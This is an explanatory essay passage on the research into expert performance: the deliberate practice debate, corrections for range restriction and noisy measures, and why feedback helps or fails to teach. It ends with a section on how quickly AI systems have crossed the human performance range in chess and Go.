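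In *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice* (2019), Ericsson and Harwell therefore reanalysed the 2014 data. They kept a correlation only if the study measured reproducible performance, the practice aimed to improve that performance, and people practised alone or with individual supervision. Fourteen correlations met these criteria, none of them from the professions. Across these fourteen, practice explained 29% of the variance in performance, or 61% after correcting for measurement error.

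In reply, Hambrick and colleagues accused Ericsson of changing his standards. In 2014, he had rejected 87 of the 88 studies, including his own studies of dart players and spelling contestants, which he had previously cited as evidence for deliberate practice. The 2019 reanalysis classed eight correlations as deliberate practice, seven of them from studies he had rejected. Two months before this reply appeared, Ericsson had answered a similar charge from Macnamara and Hambrick. He wrote that his definition had never changed, and that he had sometimes used the term for activities that met only some of the requirements.

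Ericsson was right that watching television is a poor measure of practice, and removing such measures strengthened the correlation between practice and performance. But the reanalysis gave little support to his view that a teacher is essential. Performance correlated 0.56 with practice guided by a teacher and 0.51 with practice without that guidance. The difference was far from statistically significant, though 14 correlations are too few to rule out a real difference.

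The psychotherapy researchers Miller, Chow and colleagues also reanalysed the same data and found a correlation of 0.40 for the studies they classed as deliberate practice, compared with 0.38 for all the studies. Hambrick and Macnamara objected that some of the studies classed as deliberate practice did not meet the reanalysis's stated criteria. Even if correct, a correlation of 0.40 leaves 84% of the variance unexplained.

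The theory also risks becoming impossible to disprove. Ackerman (2013), in *Nonsense, common sense, and science of expert performance*, points out that when someone practises for thousands of hours without becoming an expert, a defender can always say that the practice was not deliberate enough or the person not motivated enough.

Ericsson acknowledged that good practice can't help when a field has no valid knowledge to teach. His example was Tarot reading, where a motivated student with an experienced teacher could practise for years without getting better at predicting clients' futures. A psychologist who practises interpreting inkblots with a respected supervisor may have much the same problem.

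### Correcting for a narrow range and a noisy measure

Much of the gap between 29% and 61% depends on how well people remember their practice. This is one example of how studies often make a real relation look weaker than it is. Two of the most common causes are sampling a narrow range of people and using an unreliable measure.

Suppose all applicants to a clinical psychology course take an aptitude test. If the course admitted everyone, their scores would correlate 0.40 with their true diagnostic accuracy years later. But it admits mainly high scorers, so the standard deviation of test scores is half as large among members of the profession as among applicants.

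Set the variance in accuracy among all the applicants at 1. Aptitude contributes 0.40², or 0.16, and everything else contributes 0.84. Among members, the contribution of aptitude falls to (0.5 × 0.40)², or 0.04, while everything else still contributes 0.84. The total is now 0.88, so the correlation is √(0.04/0.88), or about 0.21. Statisticians call this range restriction. If r is the correlation among applicants and u is the members' standard deviation divided by the applicants', the general formula is:

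correlation among members = u × r / √(1 − r² + u² × r²)

Researchers also can't observe true accuracy. They might instead score each psychologist on a small set of patients, which gives a criterion with a reliability of 0.5 among members. Random errors in the criterion multiply the correlation by the square root of the criterion's reliability, here about 0.71, so the correlation drops again, from 0.21 to 0.15.

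| Group and measure | Correlation | Variance explained | People needed for a four-in-five chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants, true accuracy | 0.40 | 16% | 47 |
| Members only, true accuracy | 0.21 | 4.5% | 170 |
| Members only, criterion with reliability 0.5 | 0.15 | 2.3% | about 340 |

A study of 50 psychologists would probably find no significant link between aptitude and diagnosis, and readers might conclude that there is none. Ackerman argues that researchers have made this mistake in nearly every study that compares experts' abilities with their performance. As an extreme example, legs help people swim, but the number of legs a person has would not correlate with swimming speed among people who had trained for thousands of hours, because nearly all of them have two.

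Researchers can also work backwards from an observed correlation to estimate the true one. Dividing 0.15 by √0.5 corrects for measurement error and gives 0.21, and reversing the range formula then gives 0.40. When both measures are noisy, researchers divide the correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. Ericsson and Harwell assumed reliabilities of 0.6 for practice and 0.8 for performance. Their correlation of 0.54 therefore became 0.54/√(0.6 × 0.8), or 0.78, which explains 61% of the variance.

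The same corrections can be used to estimate how much skill the small effects in earlier sections might hide. Spengler and colleagues found that more experienced clinicians were more accurate by d = 0.12. Suppose their accuracy measures had a reliability of 0.5 and the clinicians in the studies varied only half as much in experience as the whole profession. Correcting for both would raise d to about 0.34. A randomly chosen clinician with more experience would then be more accurate than one with less about 60% of the time, instead of 53%. This calculation is rough, but it shows that quite large corrections can still leave a modest effect.

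### When a correction assumes the answer

A corrected correlation is only as accurate as the reliability estimates used to calculate it, and researchers often have to guess those. In the example of the psychologists, assuming a reliability of 0.25 instead of 0.5 would raise the corrected correlation from 0.40 to 0.53, and assuming 0.8 would lower it to 0.32. Hambrick and colleagues varied the assumed reliabilities in Ericsson and Harwell's result and found that practice explained 36% of the variance if they were 0.9 and 81% if they were 0.6. In a separate meta-analysis of music, practice correlated 0.61 with performance. If both reliabilities were 0.6, the corrected correlation would be slightly above 1, which is impossible.

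Ericsson and Harwell had some grounds for assuming a low reliability for estimates of practice. Musicians' estimates of their weekly practice correlated 0.74 with diaries they kept afterwards, and chess players' estimates correlated 0.60. Memories of practice 15 years earlier are probably less accurate. But Ericsson had previously put the reliability of such estimates at between 0.7 and 0.8. With reliabilities of 0.8 for both measures, practice would explain about 46% of the variance between people, whereas with Ericsson and Harwell's lower figure it explains more than half.

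The formula also assumes that errors in the estimates are random. If successful musicians overestimate their past practice because they think of themselves as hard workers, the original correlation is already too high and the correction raises it further. Practice explained 20% of the variance in studies that interviewed people about their past and 5% in those that used logs kept at the time. Such a bias would produce this kind of gap, although the two groups of studies may also have covered different activities.

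Correcting for noise can hide the lack of skill that a study set out to measure. If a wine judge gives the same wine 80 points and then 88, the correction can estimate how accurate the judge would be without such errors, but wineries receive the judge's actual scores. It makes sense to correct for noise in the criterion, such as the luck that affects whether a patient recovers, but correcting for a professional's own inconsistency overstates how accurate their work is in practice.

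Range corrections need similar care. The corrected figure of 0.40 is useful to a university deciding whom to admit if aptitude matters as much among rejected applicants as among accepted ones, but nobody has observed whether it does. A clinic choosing between qualified psychologists should use the figure for members of the profession.

Both sides of the dispute over practice have appealed to range restriction. In the meta-analysis of sports, practice explained only 1% of the variance among elite athletes. Ericsson and Harwell replied that a low figure is to be expected in such a narrow range. They are right, but the same argument undermines Ericsson's claim that talent hardly matters, since he too studied people who had already passed through years of selection. Hambrick and colleagues note that the 1993 paper described practice as closely related to performance even among elite performers.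 *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance* reports an effect of 0.70 in the original violin study, well above the average of 0.48 for music. An unusually strong result from such a selected group may have been partly luck.

No correction can make up for a small sample. If a study of 100 psychologists finds a correlation of 0.15, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.34. Both corrections together raise the estimate to 0.40 but widen the interval to about −0.1 to 0.7. Because the interval still includes zero, the study can't show that aptitude helps.

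### Are the comparisons fair?

Apart from measurement error, critics have questioned whether studies of experts make the right comparisons. Some of the disagreement is about what "expert" means. *The Future of Expertise* (Gobet, 2018) distinguishes experts who perform far better than most people from experts who have only a reputation or credentials. Psychologists have mostly studied the first group, such as chess masters, while sociologists have concentrated on the failings of the second, so a finding about one group doesn't contradict a finding about the other.

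Ericsson accepted that recognised experts sometimes do no better than novices. In *An Introduction to the Second Edition of The Cambridge Handbook of Expertise*, he gives stock picking, psychotherapy and forecasting as examples. But he also writes that medical specialists are far more likely than advanced medical students to diagnose a disease correctly. The flat results for busy hospitalists don't contradict this, because they compare doctors who had all finished their training.

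Readers often mistake a comparison with trained novices for a comparison with laypeople. This matters because of selection, as Ackerman argues. Researchers who study only people who have passed the entrance exams and the early years of training can't measure what the exams and training contributed. The evidence strongly supports this criticism. DellaVigna and Pope's academics did no better than PhD students but much better than online workers, and Tetlock's experts easily beat undergraduates. Goldberg's secretaries are an exception, since they matched the psychologists without any training. The criticism rules out the conclusion that anyone could do the job, but it doesn't show that years of practice add anything to training.

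Bryan Caplan objected that Tetlock left out questions that experts would find too easy. The same objection applies to other studies of expertise. Suppose 80 of every 100 patients have an obvious condition. A doctor diagnoses 98% of these correctly, and a layperson 60%. Both diagnose 11 of the other 20 correctly. A study that uses only the difficult cases will find no gap, but across all 100 patients, the doctor gets about 89 right and the layperson 59. Researchers have good reason to choose difficult cases, because easy ones can't reveal differences between doctors who all get them right. But we can then learn little from the results about the value of expertise in everyday work.

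This objection is a much weaker defence of long experience, because a recent graduate can usually handle the easy patients too. For example, the flat results for busy hospitalists came from ordinary admissions, both easy and difficult.

Experiments may also deprive experts of the information and surroundings they normally rely on. Green, Rao and Rothschild (2016), in *A Sharp Test of the Portability of Expertise*, tested this with 165 basketball writers, analysts and executives at the sports network ESPN. The experts estimated a team's chance of winning each game in a best-of-seven playoff series, and many also estimated its chance of winning the whole series. The series estimate should match the figure implied by the game estimates. A 60% chance in every game, for example, implies a 71% chance of winning the series. The experts' series estimates typically differed from the implied figure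 by 5 percentage points, compared with 10 for readers of an ESPN blog.

Months later, the researchers gave the experts the same problem with jars of marbles instead of games. The share of black marbles in each of seven jars matched a probability the expert had given for a game, and the expert estimated the chance of drawing black from at least four of the jars. The experts' average inconsistency doubled. When every jar held 95 black marbles out of 100, most of them answered 95%, but the right answer is over 99.98%. Testing them only with marbles would have missed a real skill.

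The study measured whether estimates agreed with one another, not whether they were accurate, and the marble task differed slightly from the basketball one. It still gives good reason to distrust abstract tests of experts. Comparisons with formulas also give the criticism some support, since judges in Karelaia and Hogarth's review did better when they gathered the cues themselves. But Oskamp's psychologists became more confident without becoming more accurate as they read more of a case. The therapists Goldberg followed for years worked with their own patients in their own offices, with all the usual information, and still did not improve.

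Senior staff may also get harder cases, which would hide their skill. Tsugawa and colleagues considered this possibility, but the hospitalists they studied, like Goldberg's therapists, mostly got patients according to who was available, so harder cases can't easily explain the flat results for either group. In other settings, researchers have to judge how hard cases are from information recorded before treatment. If they instead reason that a senior surgeon's patients must have been sicker because more of them died, they are assuming the skill they meant to test.

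Finally, many studies test experts on predicting an outcome when their job is to diagnose or treat a problem. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism* made this point about doctors. A doctor who is poor at predicting which patients will die may still be good at keeping them alive. The criticism holds for most studies that compare professionals with formulas, but many other studies have tested the work itself. Experience added little when Goldberg tested psychologists' diagnoses, or when the studies of therapists and hospitalists measured how patients fared after treatment.

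Testing how well experts treat patients can still reveal differences in skill that testing their predictions would miss. Birkmeyer's surgeons differed widely in operating skill, but asking them to predict which patients would have complications might not have shown this.

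## Finding out why experience fails to teach

Chess players can keep improving over thousands of hours of practice, but psychotherapists, busy hospitalists and political experts showed little or no benefit from long careers. Shanteau argued in 1992 that such differences depend heavily on the nature of the work, which researchers had neglected. Decision researchers had found that experts make flawed judgments, partly because they rely on mental shortcuts, while cognitive scientists had found that experts are competent and think differently from novices in nearly every way. Shanteau considered both findings correct but incomplete, because the two groups had studied different professions.

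In his theory, competence depends on five components: knowledge of the field, the psychological traits associated with experts, the mental skills to make hard decisions, suitable strategies for making them, and a task with the right characteristics. A stockbroker may be knowledgeable, confident, clever and methodical and still fail to beat the market, because the task doesn't reward those qualities. Shanteau listed the characteristics that separate tasks experts do well from tasks they do badly:

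| Experts tend to do well | Experts tend to do badly |
|---|---|
| The thing they judge stays the same | It changes |
| They judge objects | They judge behaviour |
| Experts agree about what they are looking at | Experts disagree |
| Problems are fairly predictable | Problems are less predictable |
| People expect some errors | People expect few errors |
| Tasks repeat | Each task is unique |
| Feedback is available | Feedback is unavailable |
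| Objective analysis is possible | Only subjective analysis is possible |
| The problem breaks into parts | It does not |
| Decision aids are common | Decision aids are rare |

The row about errors is the least obvious. One plausible reason is that a weather forecaster can admit that yesterday's forecast was wrong and look for the cause, while a judge has much less freedom to treat a wrong sentence as a lesson.

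Kahneman and Klein give the professions that Shanteau put in each group:

| Performance | Professions |
|---|---|
| Good | Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, insurance analysts |
| Poor | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts |
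| Mixed | Nurses, physicians, auditors |

Kahneman and Klein think people in most professions are expert at some of their tasks but not others. An auditor may be expert at checking what customers owe a company but much worse at noticing signs of fraud. A psychotherapist sees at once how a patient reacts to a remark, but may never find out whether a prediction about the patient's life in five years came true. It therefore makes more sense to classify tasks than professions.

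### How feedback fails

Some practitioners get no feedback. Bolger gives psychiatry as an example of a field without objective standards, where it is hard for practitioners to tell whether their judgment is improving. A psychiatrist who makes a wrong diagnosis may never learn of it, because no test will later reveal the right one.

For other practitioners, the feedback comes too late. Bolger's example is the life insurance underwriter, who decides whether to insure someone and on what terms. Most claims arrive many years later, when the underwriter may have forgotten the case or left the company.

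Prompt feedback can still be too noisy to learn from. Suppose one treatment helps 60% of patients and another helps 50%. If a therapist tries each on ten patients, the worse treatment will have the better record about one time in four. The therapist would need nearly 400 patients on each treatment to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Callahan's *Effects of Feedback, Forecast, and Standard Error Information on Policy Decisions* cites a 1980 paper by the psychologist Berndt Brehmer for the view that people learn slowly from such feedback because they expect the world to be perfectly predictable. Someone who expects this will probably abandon a good rule after a few failures.

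Practitioners may also see the results of only some of their decisions. Einhorn and Hogarth (1981), in *Behavioral Decision Theory*, point out that an employer can't observe how rejected applicants would have performed. Suppose 1,000 people apply for 100 jobs, and 70% of them could do the job well. The manager believes he is a good judge of character but chooses no better than a lottery would, so about 70 of the people he hires should do well. If the company's training raises the success rate of new staff to 80%, he will see four successes for every failure. The 900 people he rejected would have done just as well with the same training, but he can't know that.

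The next table shows what share of hires would succeed if chosen by a manager whose ratings don't predict performance, and by a fairly good one whose ratings correlate 0.30 with later performance. Both managers hire the 10% of applicants they rate highest, and ratings and performance follow a bell curve.

| | Hard job (50% of applicants would succeed) | Easy job (80% would succeed) |
|---|---|---|
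| Useless manager | 50% | 80% |
| Fairly good manager | 71% | 92% |

The useless manager with the easy job has a better record than the good manager with the hard one. Each sees only his own success rate, which reflects the applicants and the training as well as his judgment. Einhorn and Hogarth modeled this process formally in 1978 and found that people could learn to be overconfident in poor judgment, and stay that way, under a wide range of conditions.

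Memory may make this worse. Einhorn and Hogarth describe experiments with simulated opinion polls in which people remembered how many times something had happened rather than the rate at which it happened. A manager who has hired for 20 years will remember many more successes than one who started last year, even if both have the same success rate. People could therefore become more confident with experience without becoming more accurate.

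In some jobs, acting on a prediction makes it come true. Einhorn's example is a waiter in a busy restaurant who gives good service to the customers he expects to tip well and poor service to the rest. Suppose every customer tips $10 for good service and $5 for poor service. The customers he thought generous will then leave $10 and the rest $5, so he will seem to be right every time.

The waiter could test his judgment by sometimes giving good service to customers he expects to tip badly and poor service to an equal number he expects to tip well. If his judgment is worthless, the test costs him nothing, because he gains $5 from each customer in the first group and loses $5 from each in the second. But if he was right, and only the customers he expects to tip well reward good service, he loses $5 each time he neglects one of them and gains nothing from the others. Einhorn and Hogarth doubt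 that people who understand this choice would necessarily give up income to learn. Professionals may have better reasons to refuse, since a doctor can't withhold a treatment that probably works just to check a hunch.

Finally, people may ignore good feedback. *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk* (Wright, Bolger and Rowe, 2009) describes a 1986 study by Wagenaar and Keren of blackjack dealers, who see thousands of hands a week. The dealers were no better calibrated than laypeople when they judged how often certain hands occur. Wagenaar and Keren suggested that the dealers had no reason to pay attention, since they don't need this knowledge to do the job. Similarly, when Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army in the 1950s, the training school's results showed that his assessments had almost no validity, but he still felt sure about each new candidate.

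These obstacles help explain why training often improves judgment when later experience doesn't. Einhorn and Hogarth cite Brehmer's point that people learning from experience may not know that there is anything to learn, what it is, or whether they have learned it. A teacher can tell them all three, and a course can also pass on what researchers learned from thousands of cases, including comparisons that no practitioner could make alone.

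### Kind and wicked environments

Robin Hogarth, who co-wrote that review, later introduced the terms "kind" and "wicked" for the conditions in which people learn. In a kind environment, feedback is plentiful and accurate and links outcomes to the actions or judgments that produced them (Hogarth et al., 2015), while in a wicked one it is poor, misleading or missing.

His best-known example of a wicked environment involves an early twentieth-century physician, described by the medical writer Lewis Thomas, who believed he could predict typhoid by feeling the tongues of patients on his ward. He didn't wash his hands between patients, and his predictions were invariably right because he was spreading the disease, so more experience of this kind would only have made him more confident.

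Good feedback is useless if there is no pattern to learn. Waters and Gobet's *Trustworthy experts and untrustworthy experts* illustrates this with roulette. A gambler sees immediately where the ball lands and can watch thousands of spins, but on a fair wheel nothing predicts the next number.

Kahneman and Klein set two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to contain valid cues, and the expert must have had enough opportunity to learn them through long practice with rapid, clear feedback. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors in judgment, while Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions in minutes. They expected to disagree on many issues but agreed on these conditions.

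An environment can be regular enough to learn from even when outcomes are uncertain. A good poker player loses many hands, but some bets are reliably better than others, and players can learn to recognise them. Experts also don't need to be able to name the cues they use. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1993 study of nurses in intensive care units for newborns. The nurses could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests confirmed them, but at first couldn't explain how. The researchers asked about particular cases and identified the signs the nurses had used, a few of which were the opposite of the signs in adults. A later project turned the findings into a training programme for new nurses.

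The evidence for this sort of intuition is often less rigorous than the evidence against clinical psychologists. Kahneman and Klein acknowledge that researchers in Klein's tradition usually identify experts by asking their colleagues. A fire commander whom colleagues admire may well be excellent, but admiration doesn't establish skill, since people also admire wine judges and political pundits.

### Weather forecasters

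Learning Spy's *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015) quotes Hogarth's example of a kind environment, weather forecasting. American forecasters are well calibrated, and Wright and colleagues explain that their work suits learning because they regularly express their uncertainty as a probability, receive detailed feedback and work in many kinds of weather. Their predictions don't affect the weather, so their forecasts can't be self-fulfilling. The people who use the forecasts also give forecasters a reason to improve.

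Forecasters who make daily predictions can quickly discover their errors. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on 50 days in a year. If that probability is right, it will rain on about 35 of those days, typically give or take about three. If the true chance is 50%, it will rain on about 25, too few to blame on luck. Political forecasters can have far fewer cases to learn from. Waters and Gobet compare predicting Vladimir Putin's actions in the war in Ukraine to mastering a chess opening from a handful of games.

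Forecasters also see the output of statistical models before they make their own predictions, so their calibration isn't due to experience alone. Wright and colleagues cite a 1985 evaluation by Murphy and Brown in which official American forecasts were more accurate than the available statistical techniques for some kinds of weather. The forecasters evidently added something to the models, but the comparison doesn't show how well they would have done without the models. To measure the effect of experience, a researcher would have to give veterans and new graduates the same computer output and compare their forecasts.

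Weather forecasters are worse at predicting hail than at routine predictions of temperature and rain. Comparing these tasks is more informative than comparing forecasters with psychiatrists, because the same profession does both tasks. Hail is rarer than rain, so forecasters get less practice and feedback with predicting it. Hail may also be inherently harder to predict, in which case more feedback would help only a little.

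### Does the theory predict anything?

Shanteau built his table from professions whose performance researchers had already studied, so it was bound to fit them fairly well. It lists ten characteristics but only 18 professions that fall clearly into the good or poor group, and the characteristics tend to occur together. Physicists and psychiatrists differ on almost every characteristic, so comparing them can't show which ones matter.

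Some of the characteristics in the table may also be results of expertise rather than causes of it. A field that understands its problems will develop objective tests and decision aids, and its members will probably come to agree. Modern metallurgists have many of these advantages, most of which early metalworkers lacked.

The good group is less uniform than it looks. Livestock judges, for example, often disagree with one another. Soil judges can easily check their judgments against laboratory analysis, but Bolger cites a 1984 study, co-written by Shanteau, in which soil judges relied on irrelevant materials when classifying samples. Bolger suggests that these materials may be relevant to other soil problems that the judges often face. That may be true, but a theory only redescribes the results if each exception has to be explained afterwards.

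Tests of Kahneman and Klein's first condition, a predictable environment, can become circular too. They infer that long-term political forecasting is nearly impossible partly because Tetlock's experts failed at it. But statistical models did much better than those experts, so at least some of the outcomes were predictable from past data. The experts' failure on those questions must have had another cause, such as weak feedback or poor use of the evidence. A researcher needs a measure of predictability that doesn't depend on the experts, such as the accuracy of a formula on new cases.

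Experiments avoid this problem by changing one characteristic of a task and observing the effect:

- **Severity of feedback.** The experiments in *Learning From Feedback* varied how heavily a task penalised errors. People did best when the penalties were moderate. Severe penalties make feedback more precise but also more frustrating. Paying people for good results helped when the task was lenient but not when it was severe.
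- **Goals.** *Action-Based Learning* (2012) reports three experiments in which people made repeated decisions and saw the outcomes. Depending on the goal they were pursuing, they learned either accurately and efficiently or with errors and biases.
- **Structure of the problem.** *The moderating effects of problem characteristics* argues that experts should outperform novices most on moderately structured problems. Novices can also solve very structured problems, and nobody can do much with very unstructured ones. On a moderately unstructured problem, experts chose fewer but more useful pieces of information and made more accurate judgments than novices.

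The experiments on feedback and goals show that learning conditions can affect what people learn, but they cover hours of practice, not decades. Shanteau's table lacks a comparison needed to test the prediction about structure. It lists where experts perform well but not where they outperform novices, and both may perform well in a very predictable task. Researchers have also found that practice is more closely related to performance in predictable activities, but this correlation comes from comparing studies of activities that differed in many other ways.

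A better test is to apply the theory to results that Shanteau did not use. It correctly suggests that forecasters can show lasting skill in tournaments with many short questions and a score for every answer. It does less well with the psychotherapists in Goldberg's study, who could see their patients' scores but did not improve. Defenders can reasonably reply that the scores were noisy and that therapists could not tell from them what to change. But then the row "feedback is available" is too vague to predict much.

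The theory is better at predicting where experience will fail to teach than where it will succeed. Kahneman and Klein call regularity and an opportunity to learn necessary conditions for reliable intuition, so finding someone with reliable intuition in a task that offered neither would refute their claim. Their theory allows for people who fail to learn in good conditions, because talent and motivation also matter. They mention baseball scouts, who had ample opportunity to learn but, according to Michael Lewis's book *Moneyball*, gave too much weight to how players looked.

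The warning applies only to learning from experience. Shanteau lists insurance analysts among the experts who perform well, though life underwriters wait years for feedback. Underwriters can learn from tables that summarise millions of lives, just as doctors can learn from trials. They may know far more than a layperson yet gain little from another decade in the job.

### Sorting a new profession

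Wright and colleagues recommend analysing a task before relying on an expert's probabilities. The checklist below extends their questions to cover the other problems in this section, and applies them to a bank loan officer who judges which applicants will repay.

| Question | If the answer is no | Loan officer |
|---|---|---|
| Does any method predict the outcome better than the base rate? | There may be nothing to learn from the available information | Yes, but weakly, because few borrowers default |
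| Does the practitioner see the outcome whichever decision they make? | A useless rule can look successful | No, because rejected applicants never get a chance to repay |
| Does the outcome arrive soon enough to connect it with the decision? | The practitioner may forget the reasons or leave | Often not, since a borrower may default years later |
| Are there enough similar cases to outweigh luck? | Noise can hide a good rule or support a bad one | Barely |
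| Is the outcome independent of the practitioner's own actions? | Predictions can fulfil themselves | Not entirely, since charging risky borrowers more can make them default |
| Does someone keep score, and does the practitioner have a reason to look? | Useful feedback may go to waste | It depends on the bank |

If 4% of borrowers default, a loan officer who approves 500 loans will see about 20 defaults, and chance will typically move that number up or down by about four. A better approval rule that cut the default rate to 3% would prevent only about five of them, so the officer could easily miss the improvement.

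If nothing predicts the outcome, the base rate is the sensible forecast until someone finds better information. If a formula works but practitioners get weak feedback, an organisation can use the formula or improve the feedback, for example by approving a small random sample of the applicants it would normally reject. Thomas and Lawrence (2018) similarly argue in *Assessment of expert performance compared across professional domains* that advice on improving a profession must suit its current level of competence. More practice is unlikely to help a profession until it can measure its results.

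The checklist suggests that years of experience will add little to a loan officer's routine decisions. Kahneman and Klein report that formulas have largely replaced officers in this work and made decisions fairer, faster and cheaper. But Bolger cites two studies from the 1980s that offer some support for the idea that loan officers notice rare, decisive facts a formula would miss. Noticing such facts is a different task from making routine decisions, so a bank should test it separately before deciding it no longer needs experienced officers.

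## From a small gap to the width of the human range

A loan officer with 20 years of experience may judge routine applications no better than a new graduate, but we can't tell from that how good either of them is. Both could be using nearly all the information in an application, or both could be missing most of it. A better method, or a machine, could outperform them by much more in the second case.

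### Three explanations for a small gap

A small gap between experts and novices can arise in three ways. Everyone may be near the predictability ceiling because training has already taught novices most of what they can learn from the available information. Everyone may be well below the ceiling because practitioners don't get the feedback they need to improve. Or everyone may be near chance because the available information doesn't help predict the outcome. The gap could be the same size in each case, but researchers can tell the cases apart with other measurements.

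| | Near the ceiling | Stuck below the ceiling | Near chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| People compared with the base rate | Clearly better | Better or no better | No better |
| Best formula compared with people, on new cases | About the same | Clearly better | No better than the base rate |
| Average of many people's judgments compared with one person's | Little better | Often much better | No better than the base rate |
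| Effect of better feedback | Small | Can be large | None |

Tetlock's political experts performed below the ceiling on at least some questions, since statistical models did much better. DellaVigna and Pope's academics also did, since averaging their forecasts nearly halved the error. Doctors who predict patients' outcomes may be closer to the ceiling, because they clearly beat chance and rank patients about as well as statistical models do. Stock pickers are near chance when they predict a share's next move.

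If a formula beats practitioners on new cases, they must have been performing below the best achievable level. A tie is weaker evidence about how close they are to that level, because the formula and the practitioners may be missing the same thing.

### A simple model of learning from outcomes

A simple model shows how feedback, complexity and noise affect the gap. It is an illustration and doesn't describe any real profession. Suppose that ten cues determine an outcome, apart from some noise:

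outcome = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀x₁₀ + noise

The x's are the cues, which are unrelated to one another and follow bell curves, and the w's are their correct weights. The noise has a variance of 1, and nothing can predict it. A learner doesn't know the weights and estimates them by finding the ones that best fit past cases. With k cues and n known outcomes, the learner's average squared error on new cases is

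1 + k / (n − k − 1)

The 1 is the noise, which nobody can avoid. The fraction is the avoidable error from getting the weights slightly wrong. With ten cues and many known outcomes, it is roughly 10/n.

Suppose also that the cues account for as much of the variation in outcomes as the noise does. Someone who ignores the cues and always predicts the average outcome will then have an error of 2, while the lowest possible error is 1.

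| Learner | Known outcomes | Avoidable error with 10 cues | Avoidable error with 50 cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 100 | 0.112 | 1.020 |
| Veteran of 5,000 cases who learns every outcome | 5,000 | 0.002 | 0.010 |
| Veteran of 5,000 cases who learns 2% of outcomes | 100 | 0.112 | 1.020 |
| Program | 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.00005 |

With ten cues, the novice is already close to the best achievable accuracy. The veteran with full feedback has seen 50 times as many outcomes, but the veteran's total error is only about 10% lower (1.002 instead of 1.112). The program's error is just 0.2% lower than that veteran's.

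With 50 cues, the novice has seen too few outcomes to estimate so many weights, and does slightly worse than someone who ignores the cues. Full feedback halves the error, from 2.02 to 1.01. But a veteran who learns only 2% of outcomes does no better than the novice, and the program's error is half of theirs.

The veteran with 2% feedback matches the novice in both tasks, so a researcher would find no effect of experience in either. But a better method could remove about 10% of their error in the simple task and 50% in the complicated one. The gap between experts and novices is therefore a poor guide to how much their performance could improve.

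Headroom is large when a task has many useful cues and people know few outcomes, but tiny when the cues predict little, however many outcomes anyone knows. Suppose the variance of the noise stays at 1 but the cues account for a variance of only 0.02. Always predicting the average then gives an error of 1.02, and even a program trained on a million outcomes can reduce that by at most 2%. A novice who trusts weights estimated from 100 cases will do worse than one who ignores the cues.

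Real novices can weight the cues equally or learn good weights from a teacher, so the model exaggerates how badly they would do with 50 cues. The model also assumes that everyone applies their weights perfectly, but in Karelaia and Hogarth's review, judges' average consistency was 0.80. If random error caused all of that inconsistency, it would add 0.56 to the squared error, five times what the novice adds by getting ten weights wrong. A veteran with full feedback could therefore know the right weights and still do considerably worse than a machine.

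The program has an advantage only if someone recorded the outcomes. If 10,000 practitioners each learn 100 different outcomes, pooling their records gives the program a million. If nobody finds out what happened, the program has no more to learn from than the practitioners do.

### Why practitioners can stay far apart

When feedback is weak, practitioners can improve little with experience and still differ widely in skill. In the model, practitioners who each know 100 outcomes have learned from different cases, so some estimate the weights much better than others. With 50 cues, nine in ten of them will have an avoidable error between about 0.6 and 1.6. If they learn nothing more, those differences will last for their whole careers. If they each knew 5,000 outcomes, nearly all of them would have an avoidable error between 0.007 and 0.014.

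Good feedback therefore reduces differences in skill between people as well as bringing them closer to the best possible performance. Without it, an early advantage from talent, temperament or a good teacher can last for decades. This may help explain why some psychotherapists get much better results than others, even though experience barely changes their results.

The human range can be wide even when the average gap between experts and novices is small, because it runs from the novice to the best human, who may be far ahead of the typical expert. *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum* argues that in many cognitive tasks, the median practitioner is much closer to a beginner than to the best people in the field.

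### The argument that AI will cross the range quickly

The width of the human range matters in debates about AI because it affects how long people would have between the first AI system that matches a novice and the first that matches the best human:

crossing time = width of the human range / rate of improvement

The width of the human range and the rate of AI progress must be measured on the same scale. In chess, human ratings run from about 800 for a beginner to a record of 2,882. Computers took about 49 years to cross that range, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), an average gain of about 42 points a year. At twice that rate, they would have taken about 25 years.

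The best-known argument for a fast crossing comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. In *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), he argued that people overestimate the width of the human range because they deal only with other humans. They imagine a scale of intelligence with a "village idiot" at one end and Einstein at the other. Yudkowsky drew a much longer scale, with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the low end. He put the last two close together, reasoning that all human brains have the same basic design. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later suggested, following Yudkowsky, that Einstein is probably closer to the village idiot than to a superintelligence.

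Yudkowsky's essay is about the distance between minds, and *Two explanations for variation in human abilities* explains what a narrow human range would imply for time. AI would probably "swoosh right past human level" soon after reaching the bottom of the range. For example, if AI took 60 years to reach the village idiot and the human range were 1% as wide as the distance already covered, AI would cross it in about seven months at the same average speed.

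AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* accepts that human brains are very similar but rejects the conclusion drawn from this. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* explains why. Breaking a random part of a machine often makes it much worse, but that doesn't mean the machine was easy to design or that adding a random part would improve it. Harmful mutations could likewise make people differ widely in ability without making the better brain easier to build. Runners' bodies also have nearly identical designs, but the fastest runners run a mile about four times as fast as mediocre ones.

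AI Impacts concludes that the human range looks wide compared with the space below it, at least on tasks people care about. In one mathematics competition for university students, a third of entrants scored zero and one entrant scored 100. AI Impacts acknowledges that learning may cause some of these differences in performance. The objection to Yudkowsky's inference is more persuasive than any particular estimate of the width, because the similarity of human brains doesn't show how much work it takes to get from one level of performance to another. Yudkowsky has since said that he underestimated how long AI would take to go from the village idiot to Einstein.

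### Measured crossing times

AI Impacts avoided the problem of comparing brains by measuring how long programs had taken to cross the range in particular tasks.

*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) relies on informed guesses that programs were better than human beginners by 1987. Programs finished crossing the human range in 2017, when AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie. They played only three games, but a version of AlphaGo announced later that year won 89 out of 100 games against the version that had beaten Ke.

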